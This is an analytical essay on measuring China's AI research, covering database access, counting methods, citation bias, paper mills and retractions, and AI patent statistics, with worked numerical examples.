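An analyst without access can ask a colleague at a library that has it. In 2023, someone who had lost access to CNKI's theses might have got them through a library in Hong Kong. This works well for following one laboratory but poorly for counting papers, because the colleague has to search by keyword and download papers one at a time. A partner inside China can do much more, as Wanfang's help to Zhang and colleagues showed, but needs an employer's permission and probably wouldn't get it for a study of military AI.

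Old copies of the data are complete up to the day access ended. CSET's CNKI records begin in 2005 and remain useful for history, but they can't show whether a laboratory that went quiet last year is still publishing in Chinese. The researchers who spoke to The China Project said they had managed to keep working, and the article mentions Taobao, an online marketplace, as a possible source of data. A buyer there would have little way of knowing whether a file was complete.

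Even with CNKI, analysts who relied on citations lost most of the Chinese literature. Rahkovsky and colleagues matched only about half of the non-Chinese references in CNKI papers to a known article, compared with about 75% for Web of Science. Of 33.5 million documents with Chinese titles, only 4 million had both a reference and a citation that the team could trace. The team built its map of research topics from documents that had both, and later added others that it could link.

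Machine translation has made individual papers easy to read. In an example from East View's *China Research Spotlight*, CNKI provides an English abstract for a survey on AI in 5G networks, and a reader can put the survey through Google Translate. Someone who reads Chinese still needs to check specialist terms.

ETO describes translating every title and abstract in its collection as "cost-prohibitive", much as Bagnall did for Soviet science. Its software looks for AI papers only among those with an English title or abstract. But ETO already runs English abstracts through a language model to pick out work on chips and on language models, so it could perhaps afford to translate just the Chinese abstracts. This would help with only a minority of CNKI records, because most came with English titles and abstracts. Getting the records is a harder problem than translating them.

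### When a lost source looks like lost research

Suppose an analyst collects 1,000 Chinese AI papers a year, 300 of them from a source that no other database duplicates. If that source closes and Chinese researchers write another 1,000 papers the next year, the analyst will see only 700. Measured output will fall by 30% even though real output hasn't changed.

If research is also growing, the calculation is:

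measured output ÷ last year's measured output = (1 + *g*) × (1 − *s*)

Here *g* is the real growth rate and *s* is the share of papers that came only from the closed source. With 10% growth and a 30% share, 1.1 × 0.7 = 0.77, so the chart shows a 23% fall in a year when research grew by 10%. Research would have to grow by 43% to keep the line level.

The fall can be much steeper in one subject. Say that 50 of the 1,000 papers were about military uses of AI and that 40 of those came from the source that closed. Even with no real change in the research, the count of military papers drops by 80% and the count of all the others by about 27%. An analyst who already suspected China of hiding its military AI would take this as confirmation.

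Analysts usually correct for this by removing the closed source from the earlier years as well. With 10% growth, they would then compare 700 papers with 770 and get the growth rate right. Zheng and colleagues did this when they removed the CNKI papers from the OpenAlex data. The method can still fail if researchers change where they publish. If Chinese researchers have switched from English journals to Chinese ones since 2020, the remaining databases will show a decline even if the total amount of research hasn't fallen.

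A published series can also change its scope between editions. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2025), which draws on CSET's figures, described the series as covering publications in English and Chinese. The 2026 edition describes it as covering only articles with an English title or abstract. A reader comparing the two might mistake the narrower scope for a fall in Chinese research. The data may have changed before the description did, since ETO's log records new sources in November 2023. ETO also warns that the latest two years may be materially incomplete, so a chart can dip at the end even when the sources stay the same.

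### How much the loss matters

Losing access to CNKI matters fairly little for judging China's best models. Leading AI researchers present their work in English at international conferences. CSET found that China's share of the papers at 13 top AI conferences rose from 13% in 2010 to 31% in 2019. Researchers on the science foundation's most prestigious projects also favoured English more than those on its other projects did. An analyst can test an open-weight model without reading Chinese.

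The loss is more serious for anyone who wants early warning or wants to know where China is applying AI. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research*, a study of Chinese work towards general AI, argued that the United States needed a national program to secure access to foreign scientific publications and avoid surprise. CSET does this kind of work itself and might benefit from such a program, but the finding that Chinese versions tend to appear first supports its case. CNKI also includes research from companies. East View, which sells access to CNKI, reported around 2021 that three of the database's five most published authors on AI were from Tencent.

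An analyst should also check the Chinese literature when a researcher seems to stop publishing. If an engineer's English papers stop in 2021, she may have joined a secret project, or she may have followed the government's advice and started publishing at home. An analyst who still has access to CNKI might find out in a few minutes by searching for her Chinese name.

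## Counting AI papers by country

An analyst who has the records still has to decide which papers are about AI, which country each one belongs to, and whether to count all of them or only the influential ones. China's share of the world's AI papers is 17.8% in one well-known count for 2024 and nearly 36% in another for 2025, though both use OpenAlex. China comes first in both, so its lead is fairly certain, but the size of the lead depends on the method.

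### What counts as an AI paper

CSET's *Identifying AI Research* compared four ways of picking out AI papers. The simplest is a keyword search, which takes every paper whose title or abstract contains a phrase such as "machine learning". This misses papers with unusual wording. For example, a title search for common AI phrases would miss "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Analysts can also use the subject labels that a database attaches to papers, or group related papers into clusters and keep the clusters that are mostly about AI.

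The remaining method is to train software on labelled examples. Researchers who post preprints on arXiv choose a subject category for each one, so the site supplies many papers already labelled as AI or as something else. For papers in English, CSET recommends software trained on these labels. The other methods missed more of the papers from important AI conferences and made far more mistakes on arXiv's science and engineering preprints. CSET didn't test Chinese keyword searches on Chinese papers, so a count that covers both languages may be less accurate in one than in the other.

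Differences in how sources define an AI paper probably explain most of the huge differences between published totals. For 2024, the data company Digital Science counted about 60,000 AI papers worldwide, according to Ellis (2025), in *New report shows China dominates in AI research*. The total in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) is about 258,000. A white paper by Fudan University, a Shanghai research institute and Nature Research Intelligence put it at 954,500, according to China Daily's *China emerges as global powerhouse in AI publications, white paper says* (2025). The white paper's count for China alone, reported in Yicai's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* (2025), is 273,900, which is more than Stanford HAI's worldwide total.

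Stanford HAI starts with the papers that OpenAlex classifies as computer science. Its software compares each title and abstract with a list of about 2,400 AI topics, looking first for exact phrases and then for related terms, and discards matches that don't fit the rest. By this test, 41% of computer science papers are about AI. A paper on using machine learning to read X-rays might not count, because OpenAlex might file it under medicine. The Shanghai white paper was about AI in science, so it presumably included many such papers.

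Changing the definition of AI can also change countries' shares of papers. Because Chinese groups are prominent in computer vision, a definition that includes more vision research will tend to favor China. Stanford HAI treats computer vision as part of AI, and it was the second-largest topic in the 2024 count. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, by Jason Hung, uses data that include a vision paper only if OpenAlex has also labelled it as AI or machine learning.

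Gaps in a database's Chinese coverage can also distort trends. In Hung's series, China's share falls from 28.7% in 2010 to 17.0% in 2015, then doubles by 2025. Hung finds a statistical break in 2012 in the trends for China, the European Union and India, and links it to the breakthrough in deep learning and to Chinese investment. But the loss of the CNKI papers from OpenAlex after 2011 would have lowered China's share and raised everyone else's, which may be why the three trends broke in the same year.

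### Which country gets the credit

Analysts normally assign a paper to a country by its authors' employers, since databases don't record nationality. A Chinese citizen working at MIT therefore counts as American. When the employer is missing from the paper, the database OpenAlex may infer it from the author's other recent work.

Suppose a paper has three authors in China and one in the United States. Whole counting credits each country with one full paper. Fractional counting by author gives China 0.75 and the United States 0.25. An analyst could also split the credit equally between the countries, giving each 0.5. Hung's data use fractional counting by author, so a paper with four authors in the United States, one in China and one in France counts as 4/6 for the United States and 1/6 each for China and France.

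Whole counting is a good way to find out how many AI papers Chinese researchers took part in, but fractional counting is better for estimating how much of the world's AI research they did. Neither method works well for joint appointments. If an author has posts in Beijing and Boston, the credit depends on which employers the database recorded.

The effect on national totals is easier to see with 100 imaginary papers. Of these, 30 have authors only in China, 10 have authors only in the United States, and 50 have authors only in other countries. The remaining 10 each have three authors in China and one in the United States.

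| Rule | China | United States | China's output as a multiple of America's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole counting | 30 + 10 = 40 | 10 + 10 = 20 | 2 |
| Fractional counting | 30 + 7.5 = 37.5 | 10 + 2.5 = 12.5 | 3 |

Whole counting adds the same number of joint papers to both countries, which brings the ratio of their totals closer to one. Fractional counting usually helps the country that does more of its work alone. That is probably China, since Digital Science found that it relied less on collaboration with the United States, Britain and the EU than they did on collaboration with China. The result also depends on how many authors each country has on the joint papers. If each joint paper had three American authors and one Chinese one, the multiple would be 1.9 rather than 3.

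Whole counting also makes percentages ambiguous, since an analyst can divide by papers or by credits. The 100 papers produce 110 credits, because each joint paper counts twice. China took part in 40% of the papers but has 36% of the credits. Stanford HAI uses whole counting, and its shares add up to 100%, so it seems to have divided by credits.

### Why the published shares differ

Stanford HAI's shares for 2024 are 17.8% for China, 11.1% for Europe, 7.6% for India, 7.3% for the United States and 17.1% for the rest of the world. The rest are the 39.3% with no known country. Hung's shares leave such papers out, because they add up to 100% across countries. To compare the two, divide Stanford HAI's figure for China by the part of the total that has a known country:

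17.76 ÷ (100 − 39.25) × 100 = 29.2%

The same calculation raises the American share from 7.3% to 12.0%. Hung also gives China a figure of 33.1% for 2024, so readers can go from one count to the other in steps.

| Step | China's share |
|---|---|
| Stanford HAI's figure for 2024 | 17.8% |
| Leave out papers with no known country | 29.2% |
| Switch to Hung's definition of AI and to fractional counting | 33.1% |
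| Move from 2024 to 2025 | 35.9% |

About 11 of the 18 percentage points between the two figures come from the papers with no known country. The definition of AI and the counting rule together account for about 4, and the extra year for nearly 3. This breakdown assumes that the papers with no known country come from the same mix of countries as the rest, which may be wrong. Hung warns that the 2025 data are provisional, because OpenAlex had not yet added all of that year's papers.

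Papers with no known country can also make a country's output seem to fall. Stanford HAI reports that the American share of AI papers fell by three percentage points in 2024, while the American share of citations barely moved. The share of papers with no known country jumped in the same year, which would have lowered every country's share even if no country had published less.

Comparing countries with each other is safer than comparing them with the world total, because it leaves out papers with no known country. China's output is 2.4 times America's in Stanford HAI's count for 2024 and 3.0 times in Hung's for 2025. Digital Science found that in 2024 China matched the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU combined. Stanford HAI's figures are consistent with this, with 17.8% for China and 18.3% for the United States and Europe together. In Hung's figures, China is clearly ahead, with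 35.9% against 27.2% for the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU.

Combined totals like these also depend on how the analyst treats a group of countries. Under whole counting, a paper by a French and a German researcher counts twice if the analyst adds up the EU members' totals, and once if the analyst treats the EU as a single unit. Digital Science found strong collaboration within the EU, so this choice could noticeably change the EU's total.

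The white paper's 29% for China is almost the same as Stanford HAI's adjusted figure, even though the white paper counted nearly four times as many papers. Some of that agreement is probably luck. Still, national shares vary much less than totals do, so an analyst should trust "China published over twice as many AI papers as the United States" more than "China published 273,900 AI papers".

### India, Europe and other countries

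India's share of the world's AI papers has risen almost as sharply as China's, from 1.1% in 2000 to 9.8% in 2025 by Hung's count. Whether India has passed the United States depends on the method. India is slightly ahead in Stanford HAI's figures for 2024, but the United States is still ahead of India in Hung's for 2025, with 12.0%.

The EU's share fell from 29.5% to 12.4% over the same 25 years, and Japan's from 8.9% to 3.1%. South Korea's rose from 1.8% to 3.0%. In 2025 Germany and the United Kingdom each had a little under 3%.

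A country's share of AI papers can fall while its output grows. Digital Science found that the world's yearly output of AI papers grew about sixfold between 2000 and 2024, so a country whose share halved would still have roughly tripled its output. The American share fell by a little more than half, which means American output still grew.

### Highly cited papers

Analysts who want to measure influence usually count citations, or count only the most-cited papers. Citation counts also have problems, since researchers favor their compatriots' work and some citations are fraudulent, but they give less weight to papers that nobody uses.

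For each year, Stanford HAI lists the 100 AI papers with the most citations and credits every country that contributed to each one.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64 | 58 | 50 | 46 |
| China | 33 | 34 | 34 | 41 |

The American decline looks more certain than the Chinese rise. If each year's list were a random sample, chance alone would typically change a country's count by about seven between two years. China's gain of eight is only slightly larger than that, but America's loss of 18 is much larger. The lists aren't random samples, but with only 100 papers on each, a few papers near the cut-off can noticeably change a country's count.

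The ranking also depends on how Stanford HAI assigned papers to countries. It used the location of each organisation's headquarters, so a paper from Microsoft's Beijing laboratory would count as American. It also listed Hong Kong separately, with 15 papers in 2024. If Hong Kong counted as part of China, the Chinese total would be between 41 and 56, depending on how many papers the two wrote together, and the United States might no longer be ahead.

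Several other countries do well on this measure for their size. Australia had 14 of the top 100 papers in 2024, the United Kingdom 9, Germany 8, Switzerland 7 and Singapore 6. India had only 4, despite publishing about as many AI papers as the United States.

The answer also changes with the cut-off. A list of the top 100 papers covers about 0.04% of the AI papers that Stanford HAI found for 2024, while a list of the top 10% would include nearly 26,000. Poleg's *U.S. vs. China in Highly Cited AI Research* uses the top 10% and finds that China had overtaken the United States by 2022. In Stanford HAI's top 100 for 2022, the United States led China by 58 to 34. The two define AI differently, so the cut-off may not explain the whole gap. But CSET also found that each country's share of highly cited AI research varied with the threshold. China seems to have caught up in the top 10% before it caught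 up in the top 100.

Joint papers matter more in counts of highly cited papers than in simple counts. CSET found that, across all fields of science from 2010 to 2022, 33% of China's collaborative papers (presumably those with foreign co-authors) were among the top 10% by citations, compared with 10% of its other papers, the share expected of average work. US-Chinese collaborations made up a notable share of both countries' highly cited AI papers, and whole counting gives each country full credit for them.

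Chinese papers received 20.6% of all AI citations in Stanford HAI's 2024 data, compared with 19.5% for Europe and 12.6% for the United States. China had 2.4 times as many papers as the United States but only 1.6 times as many citations, so the average American paper was cited about one and a half times as often as the average Chinese paper. Digital Science puts China's share of citation attention at over 40%. Digital Science's much narrower definition of AI may explain some of the difference, and so may the papers with no known country in Stanford HAI's data.

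### Citation delay

Citations take time to accumulate because other researchers have to read a paper, do their own work and publish it. Suppose every good AI paper gains 10 citations a year. By the end of 2025, a paper from January 2024 will have about 20, and an equally good one from December 2024 will have about 10, so a list of the most cited papers of 2024 will favor the January one. Stanford HAI warns that its top 100 may change as citations accumulate.

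OpenAlex deals with some of this by comparing each paper only with others of the same type, field and year, so older papers don't rank higher just because of their age. The comparison doesn't help much when the papers are all recent, because most of them have few citations, and two or three more citations can put a paper in the top 10%.

Poleg therefore gives papers three years to collect citations. The series ends with papers from 2022, which had until the end of 2025. This makes the comparison more reliable, but it leaves out almost everything written since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2026, a fairly reliable measure of influence is four years old, and an analyst who wants one that is only two years old has to accept that it is shaky.

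Hung compares citations per paper without waiting for recent papers to collect them. The American average falls from about 70 for papers published in 2000 to about 15 for those published in 2025. Hung treats this as a sign of decline, but the average would have fallen anyway because the older papers had 25 years to collect citations and the newest had a few months. The Chinese average rises to about 38 by 2025, which is implausible for papers that had just appeared. Hung concludes that China passed the United States on this measure in about 2018 or 2019, which contradicts Stanford HAI's 2024 data. Hung also estimates that China had about 48% of high-impact papers in 2025, but this figure too depends on papers that were too new for their impact to be clear.

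### Volume as evidence of capacity

The best argument for counting papers is that a country with many AI papers has many people who can do AI research and is training more. Digital Science counted 30,000 active AI researchers in China and 156 Chinese institutions that each published more than 50 AI papers in 2024. According to Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* (2025), Digital Science contrasted this spread with the West's more clustered research hubs. Companies can hire from all of these institutions, and the government would find it hard to hide a research base that large.

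The number of researchers isn't independent of the number of papers, though. Digital Science probably identified active researchers by their papers, since its database is built around publications. If Chinese universities push people to publish more, both counts could rise without any gain in ability.

Paper counts are a much weaker guide to the quality of a country's best models, which come mostly from companies. India's narrow lead over the United States in Stanford HAI's count does not mean that Indian models are better. Hung cites research by Jurowetzki and colleagues, who found that deep learning specialists and highly cited researchers were the most likely to leave American universities for technology companies. Much of their work there may never appear in OpenAlex.

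Even the most cited papers come mainly from universities. Industry produced 19 of Stanford HAI's top 100 in 2022 but only 6 in 2024, while companies' share of notable new models kept growing.

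## Correcting for paper mills and inflated citations

Some papers in a national count are fabricated, and some citations are favors between colleagues. Journals retract Chinese papers several times as often as other countries' papers, and Chinese papers get an unusually large share of their citations from other Chinese papers. Correcting for these problems substantially reduces China's citation totals. It reduces China's lead in the number of papers much less, unless fakes are far more common than anyone has shown.

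### Why researchers buy papers

In a survey in 2022 and 2023, 46.7% of medical residents at large hospitals in southwest China said they had bought or sold papers, written papers for others or let others write theirs. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) cites the survey and mentions lack of training and opportunity as common motives. A young doctor who needs publications to advance but spends the week on the wards has a clear reason to pay for one. RetractBASE's *2025 Annual report* lists China Medical University, Central South University and Sichuan University, which all have large hospitals, among the universities whose entries in a database of retractions grew fastest in 2025.

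The pressure extends beyond medicine. *The Impact of International Collaborations with Highly Publishing Countries in Computer Science* (2025) reviews earlier research and gives the need to do well in evaluations as a common explanation for high retraction rates in some countries. In China, cash incentives seem to have increased the number of weak papers, much as subsidies increased the number of weak patents. Some employers credit only papers in journals that Web of Science or Scopus lists. People who buy papers therefore want them in those journals, and the fakes end up in the databases that analysts use to count publications.

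China reformed how its universities judge researchers in 2020, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences has since published several editions of a list of suspect journals. It is hard to tell whether either measure has worked. *Mapping Academic Integrity* (Zhou, Lou and colleagues, 2025) found that journals had retracted about 12,000 of the articles published worldwide in 2022, more than for any other publication year, so paper mills were still thriving two years after the reform. Journals issued over 14,000 retraction notices in 2023, over 10,000 in 2024 and over 9,000 in 2025. That decline could mean less fraud, or only that one publisher had finished a large clean-up.

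### How a paper mill works

A paper mill is a business that sells authorship of fabricated or low-grade papers. According to Richardson and colleagues, a mill writes manuscripts in batches, reusing images and text, and then needs a journal that will accept them. Some mills work through brokers, who have an arrangement with an editor or control the journal outright. If a database drops the journal, its papers lose their value to customers, and the mill moves to another.

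Richardson and colleagues tracked one business, ARDA, through archived copies of its website. ARDA offered guaranteed publication in 14 journals in January 2018 and 86 in March 2024. Scopus later dropped a third of the Scopus-indexed journals ARDA offered in 2020, compared with 0.5% of all the journals it covered. One special education journal on the list published an article on detecting malware. In five of the journals, more than half of the authors whose countries the team could identify were from India, Iraq or Indonesia, so the customers of such businesses are not all Chinese.

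### How investigators find the fakes

One fake paper can be hard to spot, but a batch leaves patterns. Investigators look for images reused across supposedly different experiments, or for text and layouts shared by unrelated groups. They also search for "tortured phrases", which appear when an author runs copied text through software that swaps in synonyms to get past a plagiarism check. Such software might turn "artificial intelligence" into "counterfeit consciousness".

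Richardson and colleagues used reports of copied images to link 2,213 articles into 20 groups, the largest containing 622. The linked articles tended to appear at about the same time and with the same publishers, as they would if a mill had placed them in batches. Journals had retracted only 34% of them.

The team also looked for editors who accepted bad papers more often than chance would explain. The journal *PLOS ONE* names the editor of each article, so the team could compare 18,329 editors. The team flagged 45, who had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30.2% of its retracted ones. More than half of the 45 had also written retracted papers, and some regularly sent their work to one another.

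The test more relevant to AI covered conferences run by IEEE, a large engineering society. Richardson and colleagues checked 19,969 of them and flagged 183 for an abnormal number of papers with tortured phrases. At least seven series that ran for three or more years had the problem every year. An analyst could exclude such series from a count and lose under 1% of the conferences.

The team collected 32,786 suspected mill papers. The yearly number had been doubling every 1.5 years, compared with 15 years for all publications. These figures include only papers that somebody has reported, and experts think most mill papers remain undetected. Some of the growth may come from people looking harder.

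#### The Pharmakon network

*Beyond Retractions* (McIntosh, Sinclair and Linacre, 2026) shows how an investigation can start from a single paper. In 2022 an academic complained on Twitter of being plagiarised. The suspect paper gave two nearly identical Hotmail addresses for one author and thanked a funder, the Pharmakon Neuroscience Research Network, that did not appear in a registry of research organisations. The investigators searched the full text of other papers for the funder's name and found a fabricated network. The 2026 study covers 120 of the network's publications, which have 312 authors in 40 countries, including one who is listed on all 120.

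They then sorted the authors by how much each had published before, during and after the network's active years, 2019 to 2022. Some had long careers before and after that period, while others published only during it. An investigator could use this timing to decide whose work to check first, though it doesn't prove that anyone meant to deceive.

Publishers had retracted only three of the network's papers by late 2025, so removing retracted papers from a national count would have left nearly all of the network's papers in. These papers also had a median of 41 citations, so counting only well-cited work would not have removed them either.

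### What retractions measure

Journals retracted 26.1 of every 10,000 Chinese papers from 2020 to 2022 and 5.9 of every 10,000 from the rest of the world, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Making Sense of Retractions and Tackling Research Misconduct* (2024). Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, examined 46,087 retractions and found authors at Chinese institutions on 64.8% of them, though Chinese institutions contributed to only 16.5% of the publishers' output. (Press reports of "more than 52%" confuse this with China's share of all the countries listed on the retracted papers.)

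A retraction requires a bad paper, someone who notices it and a publisher willing to act. If two publishers each have 200 fakes among 10,000 papers, and one retracts 160 while the other retracts 10, the more honest publisher will appear to have 16 times as much fraud. Oppenlaender's figures let us calculate separate retraction rates for papers with and without Chinese authors.

| Publisher | Retractions per 10,000 papers with a Chinese institution | Retractions per 10,000 other papers |
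|---|---|---|
| Elsevier | 8 | 3 |
| ACM | 33 | 0.2 |
| IEEE | 63 | 2 |
| Hindawi | 983 | 60 |

The retraction rate for Chinese papers is over 100 times higher at Hindawi than at Elsevier. Paper mills probably did prefer Hindawi, but Hindawi also investigated its journals after Wiley bought it, and retracted papers in bulk in 2022 and 2023. PoultryMed's *Record-breaking 2023* (2023) reports an analysis by *Nature* which found that most of the retractions in 2023 were Hindawi's and that other papers had cited the retracted work over 35,000 times.

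ACM and IEEE both publish a great deal of computing research but handle bad papers differently. IEEE has retracted over 10,000 papers, usually within weeks of publication. ACM, which describes its threshold for retraction as "extremely high", has retracted 354, and 347 of those came in one quarter of 2021, when it withdrew the proceedings of two conferences. Anyone who measured fraud by counting ACM's retractions would find almost none in most years.

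The Chinese rate is higher than the non-Chinese rate at all four publishers, so differences between publishers can't explain the whole gap. Publishers may look harder at Chinese submissions, which would widen the gap, but that seems unlikely to explain a rate 30 times higher at IEEE.

### Retractions of AI papers

Zhou and colleagues put the retraction rate for journal articles in electrical engineering and computer science at 34 per 10,000 for 2000 to 2024, the highest of any broad field and about ten times the rate in physics. The rate varies greatly by topic. Journals retracted about 9% of the articles on human-computer interaction, and around a third of those on "AI-enhanced learning", a small topic within human-computer interaction.

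Paper mills seem to favor papers that apply AI to other subjects. In *When AI Meets Science*, Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) used a language model to sort 227 million works by whether they used AI methods. In the social sciences and nearly all health fields, journals retracted a larger share of the papers that used AI than of those that used other methods. In dentistry, for example, the rates were 9.2 per 10,000 for papers that used AI and 4.4 for the rest. In computer science there was no difference.

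The definition of AI affects how many fake papers get into a count. A narrow definition limited to computer science leaves out AI papers in medicine and education, where the problem is worse.

Even so, fakes would have to be extremely common to change the national ranking. In Jason Hung's count, China had 35.9% of the world's AI papers in 2025 and the United States had 12.0%. Pesquisa FAPESP reports that about 0.3% of China's papers in all fields from 2014 to 2024 have been withdrawn. If the true share of fakes were ten times higher and no other country had any, removing them would lower China's share of AI papers to 35.2%. If a fifth of Chinese papers were fake, the share would still be 31%. Two thirds of China's papers would have to be worthless for its output to fall to the American level.

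### Citations from home

Researchers everywhere tend to cite their compatriots more than the work's wider use would predict, which is called citation home bias. Even without this bias, a large country would receive many citations from home because it has many researchers who could cite its work. Correcting for the bias therefore requires an estimate of how many home citations would be normal for a country of that size.

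Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2024), in *Paper Tiger?*, assume that without bias a country would receive the same share of its citations from home as its share of the world's papers. They define home bias as the difference between the two:

home bias = share of citations from home − share of the world's papers

One study covered 3.75 million articles published in 461 leading journals from 2000 to 2021, and the 202 million citations to them. China received 57.2% of its citations from Chinese papers, 42.3 percentage points more than its size predicted. The United States received 37.1% of its citations from American papers, 15.9 points more than predicted. China had the largest home bias in 18 of 20 fields, and China's bias grew over the period.

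NBER's *China's Rise in Global Research* (2026), which summarizes work by Abhishek Nagaraj and Randol Yao, reports a similar concentration in a much larger set of 44 million publications. Between 58% and 68% of citations to Chinese papers, even breakthrough papers, came from other Chinese papers.

#### A worked correction

Suppose a country has 1,000 citations, 600 of them from home, and writes 30% of the world's papers. Its size predicts 300 home citations. Qiu and colleagues keep all the foreign citations and count only as many home citations as the country's size predicts:

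400 + 300 = 700

Each home citation counts as half a citation, since 300 ÷ 600 = 0.5. When Qiu and colleagues applied this weighting to the real data, China fell from second to fourth, behind the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. Its citation count dropped by 42.3%, from 16.9 million to about 9.8 million.

The answer depends on what the analyst assumes about the remaining citations. The correction treats 30% of the original 1,000 as normal, although that total includes the inflated citations. The analyst could instead assume that domestic researchers should cite the country's work at the same rate as foreign researchers. Foreign researchers write 70% of the world's papers and supplied 400 citations, so domestic researchers, who write the other 30%, should have supplied about 171.

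The correction also assumes that foreigners cite the country fairly. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, in *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?*, found that American researchers cited Chinese chemistry papers 28% less than papers of similar quality from other countries. If all foreigners did this, fair citation would have produced about 555 foreign citations instead of 400, and the predicted number of domestic citations would rise as well.

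| Assumption | Foreign citations | Home citations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Qiu and colleagues' correction | 400 | 300 | 700 |
| Home researchers cite at the foreign rate | 400 | 171 | 571 |
| Foreigners cite 28% too little | about 555 | about 345 | about 900 |

All of these assume that extra home citations are undeserved. But if a country specialises in computer vision, its vision researchers will cite one another often because the relevant work is done there.

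#### Are the home citations worth less?

Qiu and colleagues suggest that Chinese scientists may cite colleagues and senior figures who could influence their funding or promotion. They tested part of this idea on papers by 751 leading chemists, using software to judge whether each citing paper was on a related topic. In countries with little home bias, home citations were more likely than foreign ones to come from related work, while in China the two were about equally likely to do so. This is consistent with some courtesy citing, but it only weakly supports the correction, which counts a Chinese home citation as only about a quarter of a foreign one.

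They also found that China's home bias was about average in the reference lists of papers in the leading journals. China's high share of citations from home must therefore come partly from the many Chinese papers in lesser journals, or from foreigners citing Chinese work too little.

The study of leading journals also excludes conference papers, and with them much of AI research, but its method gives a rough idea of what a correction would do. In Stanford HAI's data for 2024, Chinese AI papers received 1.6 times as many citations as American ones. China now writes about 30% of the world's papers and gets about 60% of its citations from within China, much like the imaginary country. Taking 30% off the Chinese total and 16% off the American one would lower the ratio to a little over 1.3, still in China's favor.

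### Gaming elsewhere, and the top of the field

Researchers in other countries also inflate their publication and citation counts. Saudi Arabia has a higher retraction rate than China. Three Japanese medical researchers accounted for 38% of their country's retractions from 2011 to 2022, according to The Scholarly Kitchen. South China Morning Post's *Far more top-cited US scientists have papers retracted than peers in China* (2025) reports that more leading American scientists have had retractions than Chinese, British, Japanese and German ones combined, but this is a count, not a rate, and the United States has many more leading scientists. Analysts should therefore correct every country's figures, though China's will still change more than most.

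A better objection is that paper mills are weak evidence about the best Chinese research. People buy papers because they can't get published otherwise, and a mill has no obvious way to guarantee a place at a leading AI conference. Fake papers also don't improve a company's models, which outsiders can test directly, although developers can game model rankings too.

The objection is weaker for citations. Home bias affects even breakthroughs and papers in the best journals, so it could help a Chinese paper into a list of the 100 most cited. An analyst using such a list could count only foreign citations and see whether the ranking changes.

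Fake papers matter more to an analyst who wants to know where China is applying AI, because paper mills concentrate on particular topics. For example, journals have retracted around a third of the world's articles on AI-enhanced learning. An analyst who sees a surge of Chinese papers on that topic should read a sample of them before treating the surge as evidence of a national push to use AI in classrooms.

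## Reading AI patents

China's lead in AI patents looks even larger than its lead in AI papers. According to Stanford HAI, China accounted for 74.2% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024 and the United States for 12.1%. But Chinese applicants file only slightly more AI patents in the United States than American applicants file in China, and the United States is ahead on citations.

### What a patent record holds

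A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time, in exchange for describing the invention publicly. The record lists the inventors, the applicant (usually their employer), and the dates of filing, publication and grant. The claims define what the owner can stop others from doing, and the citations list related earlier patents and papers.

One Chinese patent in Stanford HAI's report covers software that predicts how much processing power, memory and network capacity each service on a computer cluster will need. The patent is evidence that the applicant was working on how to run large clusters, but not that the method works well or that anyone uses it.

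One invention can produce several patent records. Suppose a company in Shenzhen applies to patent a chip in China, the United States and Europe, and only the European office refuses. The company has made three applications and received two grants, but it has one patent family, the group of filings in different countries that cover the same invention. Families are the best of the three measures for counting inventions, although a company can still inflate the number by splitting one idea into several.

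Analysts should also leave out China's "utility models", which give shorter protection to small improvements. The name is confusing because an American "utility patent" corresponds to a Chinese invention patent.

### Who files AI patents

WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, counts patent families in generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Its *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026) shows that new families rose from about 14,000 a year in 2023 to 37,808 in 2025. Inventors in China contributed to over 43,000, or about three quarters, of the roughly 56,700 families published in 2024 and 2025.

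| Owner | Main business | Generative AI families, 2014–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Japanese telecoms and investment | 2,985 |
| Tencent | Chinese internet services | 2,702 |
| Ping An | Chinese insurance | 2,240 |
| Baidu | Chinese internet search | 1,902 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | State research | 1,396 |
| State Grid | Chinese electricity supply | 1,144 |
| Alphabet | American internet services, including Google | 1,083 |

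Patent counts are a poor guide to who builds the best models. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are not among WIPO's top 25 filers, and OpenAI had only 35 patent filings by late 2025.

SoftBank filed virtually all of its patent families in 2023, and they were published in 2025. They raised Japan's yearly total from 398 to 3,835 in two years and moved it past South Korea into third place. WIPO attributes the filings to SoftBank's broad AI strategy, but an employee competition may also have contributed. SoftBank Group (2023) reported that it had asked staff for ideas about using generative AI and received about 52,000 in ten days. SoftBank's website has rules for a generative AI contest, possibly a different one, that allow the company to file patents on the entries.

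Readers can easily mistake the period that a patent total covers. The Star's *China is the runaway leader in generative AI patent applications* (2024) gives over 38,200 generative AI inventions for China and nearly 6,300 for the United States over the ten years from 2014. These totals can't be for 2023 alone, because the whole world published only about 14,000 that year.

News reports can also confuse applications with grants. The Next Web (2026) wrote that Chinese entities "filed 69.7% of all AI patents worldwide", in an article that otherwise uses many of Stanford HAI's 2026 figures. Stanford HAI's figure is 74.2% of AI patents granted.

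### How China's lead changes with the measure

Counts of granted AI patents, like counts of AI papers, depend on how AI is defined. In *AI Patents in the United States and China*, Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to recognise AI patents from examples that people had labelled. On test examples, the model found 91.3% of the AI patents, and 97.0% of the patents it picked were AI patents. The US patent office's earlier software scored 37.5% and 40.5% on these two measures. The new model may do less well on borderline patents than on the labelled examples.

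Fang and colleagues counted 183,302 AI patents granted in China in 2023 and 48,197 in the United States. Stanford HAI counted about 121,000 worldwide that year, fewer than Fang's count for China alone. Fang and colleagues classify about a fifth of all patents in both countries as AI, so their definition is probably much broader than Stanford HAI's.

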